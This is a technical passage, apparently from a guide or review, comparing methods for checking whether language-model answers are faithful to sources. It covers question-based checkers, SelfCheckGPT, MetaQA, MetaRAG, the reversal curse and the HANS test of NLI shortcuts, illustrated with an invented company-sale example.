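The two best question-based methods were well ahead of the small entailment classifiers. The test suits them, though, because medical terms are the kind of detail they turn into questions. QAFactEval did about as well as PlainQAFact without using any textbooks, so the questions probably explain most of the lead. The program also added new terms instead of swapping two already in the sentence, so the test is weak evidence of how well the methods catch role reversals.

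GPT-4o was more accurate than either method. It cost about one cent per summary and took about 2 seconds, while PlainQAFact took about 30. The PlainQAFact paper defends its method on the ground that a user can inspect every step.

### Versions with newer models

Two methods from 2026 replace the specialised models with general ones. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model both to write questions of several kinds, including "how" and "why", and to answer them. The model is prompted to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the document lacks the information. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of news summaries, against 0.57 for QuestEval. On government reports, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.27, depending on how the method compared answers, and none of these correlations was statistically significant.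 The study did not include an entailment verifier, so it does not show whether newer models have changed the result of *TRUE*.

Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, use yes-or-no questions. DeepSeek-V3 writes ten questions from each text, all with the expected reply "yes", and answers them from the other text with "yes", "no" or "don't know". Raha and colleagues also tried asking for a mixture of expected replies, but the model was bad at writing questions that the text could not answer. Only 22% of the questions meant to get "don't know" got that reply when the model answered them from the text they were written from.

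The method caught 298 of 449 labelled errors in news summaries. It found 92% of errors in the relation between participants and 86% of wrong names or other entities, but only 34% of errors with pronouns and similar references. These figures measure only recall, and Raha and colleagues give no false positive rate.

A yes-or-no question also lacks the main advantage of an indirect query, because it contains the whole claim. Answering "Did Halden Foods pay $45 million?" is an entailment test in the form of a question.

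Raha and colleagues measure unsupported content by counting only the "don't know" replies to questions drawn from the generated text. This misses contradicted claims, which should get a "no". In their worked example, they count both kinds of reply as failures, and a checker should do the same.

### Questions that repeat the answer's mistake

The method's most serious weakness is that a question drawn from the answer can presuppose the error the check should find. Suppose Answer B, "Norvik bought the cheese unit from Halden Foods", also gives the date as March 2024. To test the date, a program might ask "When did Norvik buy the unit?", which wrongly presupposes that Norvik was the buyer.

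Because the question has a false premise, a strict reader model returns "unanswerable", and the checker flags the date even though the date is correct. A lenient model returns "March 2024" anyway, so the date passes and the reversal goes undetected. Only a question about the buyer or the seller would expose the reversal, which is why questions about who acted on whom are paired.

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, measured how often questions inherit errors from the summaries they are drawn from. In unfaithful summaries of BBC articles, 99% of QAFactEval's questions and 48% of QuestEval's shorter questions contained at least one word from an error. The inherited errors made correct details look wrong. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAFactEval accepted 93% of correct details when the question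 was free of such errors, but 65% when it contained invented information.

As a result, both methods were poor at locating errors. A program that just flagged nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns missing from the source did better on all three test sets. Errors carried into the questions matter less when judging the answer as a whole, because a question can pick up an error only if the answer contains one.

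A single error can also make several questions fail. Raha and colleagues give the example of a French translation that turned bats into mice. Of ten questions drawn from the translation, seven did not get a "yes" when checked against the original, and six of those seven mentioned mice. A user would see seven problems, although the translation had only two errors, the wrong animal and a wrong location.

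Shorter questions copy fewer errors from the answer, but they can be too vague. In one of Kamoi and colleagues' examples, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" gets the reply "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which the source also supports, so the checker marks Cambridgeshire as wrong. People wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths for the study, and no single length located errors better than the automatic questions did. Choosing the best question for each detail in hindsight did help, but a checker can't make that choice in advance.

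Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer entailment tests. They argue that better models will not solve the problem, since even a perfect reader model must label a question with a false premise unanswerable. A general language model, however, can be prompted to name any premise that the source contradicts. For the question about the date, a useful reply would be "The source has Norvik as the seller."

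A checker can also test a question before asking it. *ErrEval* (2026) includes a three-point scale for judging questions against a passage. A question gets the lowest score if it contradicts the passage, the middle score if the passage does not fully answer it, and the highest if it fits the passage. When the questions are drawn from the answer being checked, a question with the lowest score should count as evidence against that answer, because dropping the question would hide the error.

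### Errors that no question reaches

In the older methods, the expected reply to every question is a name or noun phrase. In Kamoi and colleagues' test sets, between 24 and 29% of the wrong words lay outside these phrases, so they were never the expected reply to a question. Such questions can miss errors in verbs, negations and conditions. If the source reported that Halden Foods had considered buying the unit, an answer saying that it bought the unit would be wrong but could still have the right company, unit and price.

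The checker can also fail to ask about a detail. The researchers You and Guo examined 324 sentences from summaries by language models and found 109 errors in their checker's results. They attributed 52 to wrong labels in the dataset. The largest group among the other 57 was 16 cases where the checker failed to pick out a number. For one sentence with a wrong value, it asked about "physicians" instead and got a matching answer.

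Newer models also write questions that miss key points. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the question sets that Nguyen and colleagues' model drew from documents covered all the key points. A fixed number of questions is part of the problem, since an answer with 30 claims needs more than ten. It is safer to split the answer into claims, write at least one question for each, and list any claim without a usable question as unchecked.

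### Wrong replies and misleading matches

Replies can share most of their words and still disagree. Nguyen and colleagues count two replies as consistent if their similarity is above 0.6, and one of their similarity measures is word overlap. "In early March 2024" and "in early March 2023" share three of their four words, so they score 0.75 and a reply with the wrong year would pass. Using embeddings instead doesn't solve this, as word overlap agreed with human ratings better than cosine similarity did in most of their tests.

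The comparison can also score a reply as a mismatch when it is reasonable in context. This happened in one of You and Guo's examples, where the summary had "infection" and the reader model's reply was "SARS-CoV-2". Combining each reply with its question, as for other short answers, gives an NLI model more context.

A general language model can also compare the replies under explicit rules. The prompt in *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, includes the instruction "Compare factual meaning, not exact wording". The model ignores formatting differences but fails a reply if the main number, name or date differs, if the reply omits a required item, or if it adds a false statement to a correct one.

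Like a verifier, a reader model can answer from memory instead of the source, and its reply may then match the answer's error. To avoid this, You and Guo chose an extractive reader model, which can only copy a passage from the source. A general model needs an instruction to use only the source and to quote it.

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) includes an example of a vague question causing a correct answer to be flagged. Its method checks an answer without source documents, by asking a model to answer again from memory. The original answer correctly said that Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. The model was then asked when Argentina won the World Cup and replied "1978, 1986 and 2022", and the method's first comparison flagged the correct year as a hallucination.

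The reply "unanswerable" needs checking too. Nguyen and colleagues had people review a set of replies. About a quarter were "unanswerable", and in 12.5% of those cases the document did contain the information. Rewording the question may find it.

### When the extra calls are worth it

A direct entailment test is the better default when you only need to know whether the source supports a claim. It requires one judgment, while the question method requires a good question, a correct reply and a sound comparison. If each of those steps were right 95% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right about 86% of the time.

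The method also costs more than listing a translation's errors directly. Using GPT-5 mini, Raha and colleagues paid about half a cent for each translation, six times as much. Nearly 90% of the input was the text, repeated for every question. Putting all the questions in one request would save most of that input, but one question may then reveal the expected reply to another. For example, "How many jobs did Halden Foods cut after paying $45 million?" reveals the price, which another question is meant to test.

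The extra calls make most sense when the user needs more than a verdict. Questions drawn from the source can reveal omissions, such as a missing termination date in the summary of a contract. Questions drawn from the answer can supply a correction, because when the two disagree, the check also returns the source's figure. Nguyen and colleagues feed such corrections back to the model that wrote the summary. For summaries that started with low consistency, the score rose by 28 to 47%, but the same method supplied both the corrections and the score, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

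Questions can also serve as a second check on a few important claims, such as those about a dose or a payment. In *TRUE*, combining Q² with two entailment methods raised the average AUROC by 0.045 over the best single method. Those models were from 2022, so anyone considering the combination today should first test whether it improves on a current verifier alone. If the two checks give different results for a claim, a person should read the passage.

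## Rewording, negating and repeating the question to see whether the replies agree

A checker can also ask a model about the same point several times, in the same or different words, and treat disagreement among the replies as a sign of error. Researchers do this in two ways. In one, the checker questions the model that wrote the answer without giving it the source, so the replies come from what the model learned in training. In the other, the checker gives a verifier the source and several variants of a claim, and the verifier judges each variant against the source. Only the second method tests whether an answer is faithful to its source, but its design comes from earlier work that didn't use a source.

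### Asking the same question again

The best-known method of this kind, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), relies on the idea that a model usually repeats a fact it has learned, while invented details change from one reply to the next. It tests this in three steps.

1. The model answers the question at temperature 0, so that it gives roughly its most likely answer.
2. The model answers the same question 20 more times at temperature 1, which lets the replies vary.
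3. The checker compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples and averages the results.

The most accurate of the five comparison methods asks a language model whether a sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 17 samples support a sentence and three do not, its average score is 3/20, or 0.15.

A cheaper version uses an NLI classifier, with the sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, but leaves the neutral score out of the formula:

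P(contradiction) = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_e) + exp(s_c)]

Suppose the raw scores are −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The usual formula gives contradiction a probability of 0.02, but this one gives 0.73. The difference may do little harm when the premises are sampled replies, because an invented detail is often missing from the other replies. But a checker that applied this formula to a source would confuse claims that the source contradicts with claims that it never mentions.

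Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision (the share of flags that are correct) over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score the proportion of sentences that are of the type being detected. For the last column, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaced the samples.

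| Task | Guessing | 20 samples | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences with any error | 73.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Find entirely invented sentences in passages that are not all invented | 29.7 | 53.2 | 65.3 |
| Find accurate sentences | 27.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |

The 93.4 is less impressive because most of the sentences were wrong. Finding invented sentences among better ones is closer to what a user needs, and using the reference text clearly worked better for that, although the text was only one paragraph long. Scores for whole passages also correlated better with human ratings when the reference text was used (0.86 against 0.78). Using four samples instead of 20 mattered less, lowering the correlation only to 0.76.

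The method is still in use. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests a word-counting version alongside other detectors, and *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the comparison to single facts instead of sentences.

Newer models improve the comparison only a little. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade the same GPT-3 passages and scored 94.1 for finding errors and 75.0 for finding accurate sentences. It then tested the method on GPT-4o's mostly wrong answers to 998 competition mathematics problems. With GPT-4o as the grader, the score for finding accurate answers was 30.6, compared with 13.7 for guessing. The best grader in that comparison, the older GPT-3.5, reached 57.6. A good result on biographies is therefore weak evidence of how well the method will work on other material.

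### Asking who wrote a paper that may not exist

Repeating a question works badly when a model can easily give the same wrong reply every time, such as "yes" when asked whether a plausible-sounding paper exists. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) therefore also asked who wrote the supposed paper. They compare this indirect question to interviewing witnesses separately with open questions.

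Each of six models suggested 1,000 titles, five on each of 200 computer science topics. The researchers labelled a title as invented if an exact-match web search found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

For the direct check, the model answered a question such as whether the paper exists ten times, and the score was the share of "yes" replies. For the indirect check, it named the paper's authors in three separate sessions. The same model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped. If two replies name the same people and the third names others, the overlaps are 100, 0 and 0%, so the title scores the average, 33%.

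For GPT-4, the indirect check separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.878, about the same as the best direct question at 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect check did better than any of the three direct questions. Combining direct and indirect checks worked best for every model, though no method worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model.

The check can miss an invented title that resembles a real one, because the replies may still agree. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named the same two authors all three times, and those two people wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check also made the opposite error, treating a real paper as invented when the model couldn't recall who wrote it.

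Separate sessions matter because a model that can see its earlier reply tends to stick to it. In an example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 defended a wrong answer by stating that 13 is a factor of 9677, although it rejected that statement when asked about it alone.

Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and point out that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. They were studying what information models have about their own fabrications.

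### Rewording and negating the answer

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, found that repeated sampling often produces nearly identical replies, so it misses errors that the model makes every time. Their method, MetaQA, changes the wording instead. It borrows from software testing the idea of a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output should respond to a change in its input. Such a rule lets a tester find faults without knowing the correct output.

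MetaQA first gets a short answer to the question. The model then writes reworded versions, which should be true if the answer is true, and negated versions, which should be false. For "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan", a negated version is "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball." The model replies "yes", "no" or "not sure" to each version separately, from memory. A reply scores 0 if it accepts a reworded version or rejects a negated one, 1 if it does the opposite, and 0.5 if it is "not sure". If the average is at least 0.5, MetaQA flags the answer.

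One test question was how much of the brain people typically use. The model gave the popular but false answer of about 10%. Most of the repeated samples contained the same figure, so SelfCheckGPT scored the answer at only 0.2. But the model rejected reworded versions of the statement when asked to judge them, and MetaQA's score was 0.75.

Yang and colleagues tested four models on 1,582 questions from three collections. These are GPT-4o's average results.

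| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |

MetaQA still missed half of the wrong answers, and about 30% of the answers it flagged were correct. With the much smaller Mistral-7B, F1 was 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. Part of that gap comes from applying the same threshold of 0.5 to both methods' scores, which may not be on the same scale. At thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, MetaQA's advantage in F1 ranged from 16% to 80%. The two methods used a similar number of tokens, roughly 15 to 18 times as many as GPT-4o's plain answer.

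### What agreement shows

Agreement among repeated replies shows that the model is very likely to give that reply, not that the reply is right. If a model gives the same wrong name 95% of the time, about 19 of 20 samples will contain it, and a sampling check will give the error a reassuringly low score of about 0.05. Drawing 200 samples would only measure the model's probability of giving that name more precisely. Rewording helps when a model's memory is inconsistent, as in the brain example, but a model that has learned an error thoroughly can accept every reworded version and reject every negation.

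Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between a statement that is correct and one that is grounded, meaning it has a basis in the training data. The 10% figure may be grounded, because many people have repeated it. Consistency checks are better at finding statements with no such basis.

Agreement between replies also doesn't show whether an answer is faithful if the model is questioned without the source. Suppose a model has answered correctly from the document that Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods for $40 million. If the checker asks for the price again without the document, the model can only guess, and its guesses will probably differ, so the checker would flag a faithful answer. With a famous company, the checker could pass an unfaithful answer, because the model may have learned the real price in training and give it every time, even though the document has a different figure.

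Repeating the question is more useful when the prompt includes the source, because differences between the replies then suggest that the passage is ambiguous or hard for the model to read. But the replies can still agree on a misreading, so the checker still has to compare the answer with the source.

### MetaRAG: judging the variants against the source

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) makes that comparison. It keeps MetaQA's variants but gives the verifier the retrieved passages and treats them as true. The procedure has four steps.

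1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes N synonym variants, which keep the meaning, and N antonym variants, which reverse it by negating the claim or using opposite words.
3. A verifier compares each variant with the passages and replies "yes" (entailed), "no" (contradicted) or "not sure" (too little evidence).
4. The program turns the replies into penalties and combines them.

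| Reply | Penalty for a synonym variant | Penalty for an antonym variant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

The score of claim *i* is its average penalty, and the score of the answer is the highest score of any claim:

S(i) = [sum of the N synonym penalties + sum of the N antonym penalties] / 2N

H = max over i of S(i)

In answer B, Norvik bought the cheese unit from Halden Foods. In answer C, Norvik sold the unit to Halden Foods and cut 200 jobs, so C splits into two claims. With N = 2 and a verifier that reads the source correctly, B and the second claim in C might produce these results.

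| Claim | Variant | Kind | Reply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Norvik purchased the cheese unit from Halden Foods. | synonym | no | 1 |
| B | Norvik acquired the cheese unit from Halden Foods. | synonym | no | 1 |
| B | Norvik did not buy the cheese unit from Halden Foods. | antonym | yes | 1 |
| B | Norvik sold the cheese unit to Halden Foods. | antonym | yes | 1 |
| C, job cuts | Norvik eliminated 200 jobs. | synonym | not sure | 0.5 |
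| C, job cuts | Norvik cut 200 positions. | synonym | not sure | 0.5 |
| C, job cuts | Norvik did not cut 200 jobs. | antonym | not sure | 0.5 |
| C, job cuts | Norvik added 200 jobs. | antonym | not sure | 0.5 |

B scores 4/4, or 1, which is the maximum. In C, the claim about the sale scores 0 and the claim about the job cuts scores 2/4, or 0.5, so the whole answer scores 0.5.

Sok and colleagues use that same threshold, 0.5. They say in one place to flag an answer if its score exceeds the threshold, and in another if it equals or exceeds it. Only the second rule flags C. One of their examples has the same problem. A chatbot tells a user that LGBTQ+ refugees automatically receive protection in a country, the retrieved legal text contains no evidence for this, and the claim scores 0.5. They suggest a threshold of 0.3 for sensitive topics, which would catch the claim, but they did not test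 that setting.

A small mistake by the verifier can also let an invented detail through. If it replied "no" to "Norvik added 200 jobs" just because the source doesn't mention this, the claim would score 1.5/4, or 0.375, and C would pass under either rule.

The score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. A verifier that replied "yes" to all four variants would give a claim penalties of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which also average 0.5. The antonyms are still useful, since synonyms alone would have given the claim a perfect 0. But a claim that is missing from the source should be handled differently from one that gets contradictory replies, so it is better to keep the replies, list a claim as "not supported" when most of them are "not sure", and send claims with conflicting replies to a person.

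The variants do not make up for a verifier that ignores word order. Given B, such a verifier might accept "purchased" and "acquired" because the names and the event match, and reject "did not buy" because of the negation, so all three replies would get a penalty of 0. Only accepting "Norvik sold the cheese unit to Halden Foods" would get a penalty of 1, so B would score 0.25 and pass. If both antonyms had been plain negations, B would have scored 0. Variants that swap the participants test for this error more directly.

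### How strong the evidence for MetaRAG is

Sok and colleagues work at the car-parts company Forvia and tested MetaRAG on 67 answers drawn from 23 of the company's internal documents. People labelled 31 of the answers as hallucinated and the rest as sound. The researchers tried 26 configurations, varying the models, the number of variants and the temperature used to write them, then ran the four most promising with five random seeds each. All four used GPT-4.1 mini to split the answers. The ensemble combined three GPT-4.1 models with Claude Sonnet 4.

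| Variants of each kind | Verifier | Temperature for variants | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ensemble | 0 | 0.920 | 0.961 | 0.940 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 0.7 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.936 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.935 |
| 2 | ensemble | 0 | 0.846 | 0.987 | 0.911 |

The configuration in the top row missed about one of the 31 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged two or three of the 36 sound ones. The bottom-row configuration missed almost none but wrongly flagged five or six. Its single-run results are unreliable because the paper lists its precision and recall in opposite order in two places.

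These scores are high, but the test is small. Catching 30 of 31 hallucinated answers is compatible with a true recall from about 83% to nearly 100%. Sok and colleagues also chose the best four configurations using the same 67 answers they report scores on, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new answers. Running five seeds doesn't correct for this, because it measures only how much the models' randomness changes the result. Other researchers cannot repeat the test because the documents are private.

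The labels apply to whole answers, so the test cannot show whether MetaRAG flagged the right claim. Because all 26 configurations were versions of MetaRAG, comparing them does not show whether checking variants of a claim works better than asking GPT-4.1 about only the original claim.

That comparison matters because the variants make checking more expensive. With five variants of each kind, the verifier gives ten verdicts per claim. Using GPT-5.2 to check an answer with 40 claims then costs $5 instead of about 50 cents, not counting the cost of writing the variants.

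### Variants that change the meaning

Both MetaQA and MetaRAG assume that the model writes the variants correctly. When it doesn't, they can flag good answers or pass bad ones.

A synonym variant can be stronger than the claim it rewords. If "cheese unit" becomes "dairy business", the source no longer entails the sentence, because Norvik may have kept its milk and butter operations. "Not sure" is then the correct reply, but the faithful claim still gets a penalty of 0.5. If the other synonym variant has the same fault and an antonym variant also goes wrong, the claim's score can reach the threshold.

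An antonym variant can accidentally restate the claim. In the brain example, one of the supposed opposites was that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, which restates the original error. The model correctly rejected it, but rejecting an antonym counts in the answer's favour. The other variants still kept the score at 0.75. When the original claim is faithful, the same fault counts against it, because the verifier accepts the restatement and the claim gets a penalty of 1.

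A claim and its antonym can both be false. Suppose the source reports that Halden kept 280 of the unit's 300 workers, but the answer says that it kept all of them. If the antonym is "Halden kept none of the workers", the verifier rejects both the synonyms and the antonyms. Each rejected synonym receives a penalty of 1 and each rejected antonym a penalty of 0, so the claim scores only 0.5 even though the source plainly contradicts it. "Halden did not keep all 300 workers" would avoid this problem, because it is true whenever the claim is false.

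Opposite verbs such as "bought" and "sold" work only if both sentences describe the same deal. MetaQA instructs the model to write negations that directly contradict the original and to avoid double negatives, but the model still produced some double negatives.

A checker can test the variants before using them, with the original claim as the premise and no source. A synonym variant should entail the claim and follow from it. An antonym variant should be contradicted by the claim, and the checker should also test whether both could be false. Discarding variants that fail takes extra calls but removes a source of error unrelated to the answer. Yang and colleagues found that MetaQA worked better at lower temperatures and that the gains from adding variants shrank, with about ten as a reasonable limit.

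### Facts learned in one direction only

Even a rewording that keeps the question's exact meaning can cause a false alarm if the model has to answer from memory. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B.

Researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that a person named Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called "Abyssal Melodies". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but the name from the description 0% of the time. For these name-first facts,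 the model given a description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

The same gap appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name that parent's child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten tries. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Reversing the question would therefore have failed to confirm about two-thirds of these correct answers.

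GPT-4's training to protect privacy may explain some of its failures, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. The figures are for models from 2023, and current models may have seen more facts in both orders, so the size of the effect needs retesting. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could supply a missing name, but MetaQA's variants contain both names and need only a yes or no, so it is less clear how much the effect interferes with MetaQA.

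Two studies from 2026 look for the cause. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, asked whether models fail because they don't learn what words such as "father" and "son" imply or because of the order of the words. They trained small models from scratch on artificial family facts. After learning "A is the father of B", a model could often answer "Who is the son of A?", with over 95% accuracy under the best conditions. Answering this requires knowing how "father" and "son" relate, but the question still goes from A to B. Accuracy was far lower on questions that went from B to A.

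The gap was similar for relations such as "friend", which mean the same in both directions, so misunderstanding the relation can't be the main reason. The gap nearly disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders during training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it arises mostly because these models learn and produce text from left to right. They tested this only on small models and text built from templates.

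Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the problem by hiding words and making the model fill them in. On invented celebrity facts, one method raised accuracy in the reverse direction from near zero to 86.4%, and another raised it to 45.0%. Both accuracies fell to 0% when the training never required the model to predict A. The models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, although the analysis could have missed a more complex link. If so, a model's failure to answer from B is weak evidence about whether it knows the fact from A.

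A checker that works from memory should not count "I don't know" in reply to a reversed question as disagreement. A reply that gives a different name is more informative, though it may be a guess.

The problem largely goes away when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of four sizes a statement in one order, with three worked examples, and asked for it in the reverse order. Accuracy was 100% except in one case, where the smallest model scored 96.7%. So if a verifier has the sentence about Norvik's sale in its prompt and still accepts answer B, it has misread the text rather than failed to recall a fact in reverse.

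## Why a claim that reverses who did what to whom can pass

Answer B is hard to catch because its wording is almost the same as its source's. Both name Norvik, Halden Foods and the cheese unit, and both describe a sale. They differ only in who sold to whom, and some models give that difference little weight when everything else matches. Unlike the reversal curse, this error can occur even when the source is in the model's input.

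### What a swap does to the verdict

Swapping two participants does not always make a claim false. The effect depends on the relation between them, as these invented examples show.

| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Foods bought this unit from Norvik. | Norvik bought this unit from Halden Foods. | contradicted |
| Norvik's chairman visited Halden's chairman. | Halden's chairman visited Norvik's chairman. | not supported |
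| Norvik's chairman met Halden's chairman. | Halden's chairman met Norvik's chairman. | entailed |
| Norvik sold this unit to Halden Foods. | Halden Foods bought this unit from Norvik. | entailed |

The first claim fails because Norvik cannot be both seller and buyer in the same deal. Relations such as "is older than" are stricter, since they exclude their reverse at any given time, not just within one event. With "visited", the reverse may also be true, so the source neither supports the reversed claim nor rules it out. The same applies to "sued", "paid" and "criticised". "Met" and "merged with" hold in both directions, so a checker that flagged every swap would raise false alarms on them.

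In the last row, the names are swapped and the verb changes from selling to buying, so the sale stays the same. Either change alone would reverse it. Answer B changes only the verb, from "sold to" to "bought from", and keeps the names in the same order as in the source. A program that compared the order of the names would wrongly pass B and wrongly flag A.

The line between "contradicted" and "not supported" is partly a convention. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) discuss a premise in which the judge helped the actor and a hypothesis in which the actor helped the judge. The actor may also have helped the judge, so the label could be "neutral". But the premise suggests that the actor did not, which fits the looser definition of contradiction that NLI annotators use. The distinction was unclear so often that the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction"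 into "non-entailment".

A check that looks only for contradictions will miss some reversals. Suppose the source reports that Halden sued Norvik, but the answer states that Norvik sued Halden. A classifier can reasonably give this claim a high neutral score and a low contradiction score, because each could have sued the other. A checker that flags a claim only when its contradiction score exceeds 0.5 would miss the error, while a checker that requires entailment would flag it. But the second checker would label the claim "not supported", the same label it gives to details that the source never mentions. A reader might then look for another document about a countersuit, when the language model more likely misread the first one.

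### The HANS experiment

McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI classifiers often ignore who did what to whom and assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This shortcut gives the right verdict if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It wrongly gives the same verdict if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

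They had reason to suspect that models learn the shortcut from MNLI, where they found 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. A model that followed the shortcut would be right on 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get those right by learning a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of 392,702, to show that the same words can carry a different meaning.

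To test for the shortcut, the researchers built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. They wrote thirty templates, and a program filled in different words to make 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right verdict for half the templates and the wrong one for the rest. Ten templates test word overlap in general, including swaps of subject and object. The other twenty test two special cases, in which the hypothesis is either a run of consecutive words from the premise or a complete clause of it. The researchers chose nouns that were plausible as either the subject or the object of each verb, so that a model couldn't reject a reversed sentence just for being absurd, as in "The book read the student."

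"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The best of the four was BERT, a language model from 2018, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT scored 0%, which means it accepted every reversal as entailed. It scored 39% on pairs where two people act together in the first sentence but one acts on the other in the second, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

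Crowd workers judged 76% of these sentence pairs correctly, and three linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas nearly all the models' errors were false acceptances. BERT seemed to have the necessary grammar, since earlier tests had shown that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use that grammar to judge entailment.

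They then generated 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, added them to the training data and retrained the models. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before). HANS contains no comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, but BERT improved on those too, by a lot for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

A model can also learn a new shortcut from counterexamples. In a further test, the researchers left some templates out of the added data. The data still included passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow from them, but none with hypotheses that did. BERT then got 0% right on passive premises with hypotheses that did follow, probably because it had learned to reject any hypothesis paired with a passive premise. A checker with this fault would flag the correct claim "Halden sued Norvik" if the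 source contained "Norvik was sued by Halden".

### How newer models do

The 0% result comes from one 2018 model with one training set, but models trained only on MNLI still get similar results. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT on MNLI ten times. The models averaged 52% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. They answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs, which works out to about 97% accuracy on entailed pairs and 7% on the others. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar 9.5% accuracy for BERT on the non-entailed pairs that test word overlap. A training method that first searches for shortcuts raised this accuracy to 54.3%, but the result varied by about 19 points either way between training runs.

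Newer small models can have the same weakness. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the verdicts of a larger one. Companies use it to make models cheap enough to run on every answer. They trained two small models this way, a DeBERTa-v3 model with 71 million parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 494 million. They also tried their own method, which adds paraphrases of the training examples and gives more weight to those on which the larger model's verdict stays stable. The table compares these models with BERT and with GPT-4o, which Min, Yang and Wein tested without giving it any examples.

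| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 52% |
| DeBERTa-v3, standard distillation | 82% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, standard distillation | 82% | 52% |
| DeBERTa-v3, new method, 50,000 examples | 87% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5, new method, 50,000 examples | 86% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82% |

The first three models score almost as well as GPT-4o on MNLI but close to chance on HANS. The new method helps only with enough data. With 5,000 examples, the DeBERTa model scored 52% on HANS even with the new method.

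These are among the smallest models in use, and all of them were trained for the task on MNLI. A larger classifier with different training can do much better, as the one in *TRUE* did on the word-swapped pairs of PAWS. So a buyer cannot tell from the label "NLI classifier" whether a product will detect a reversal.

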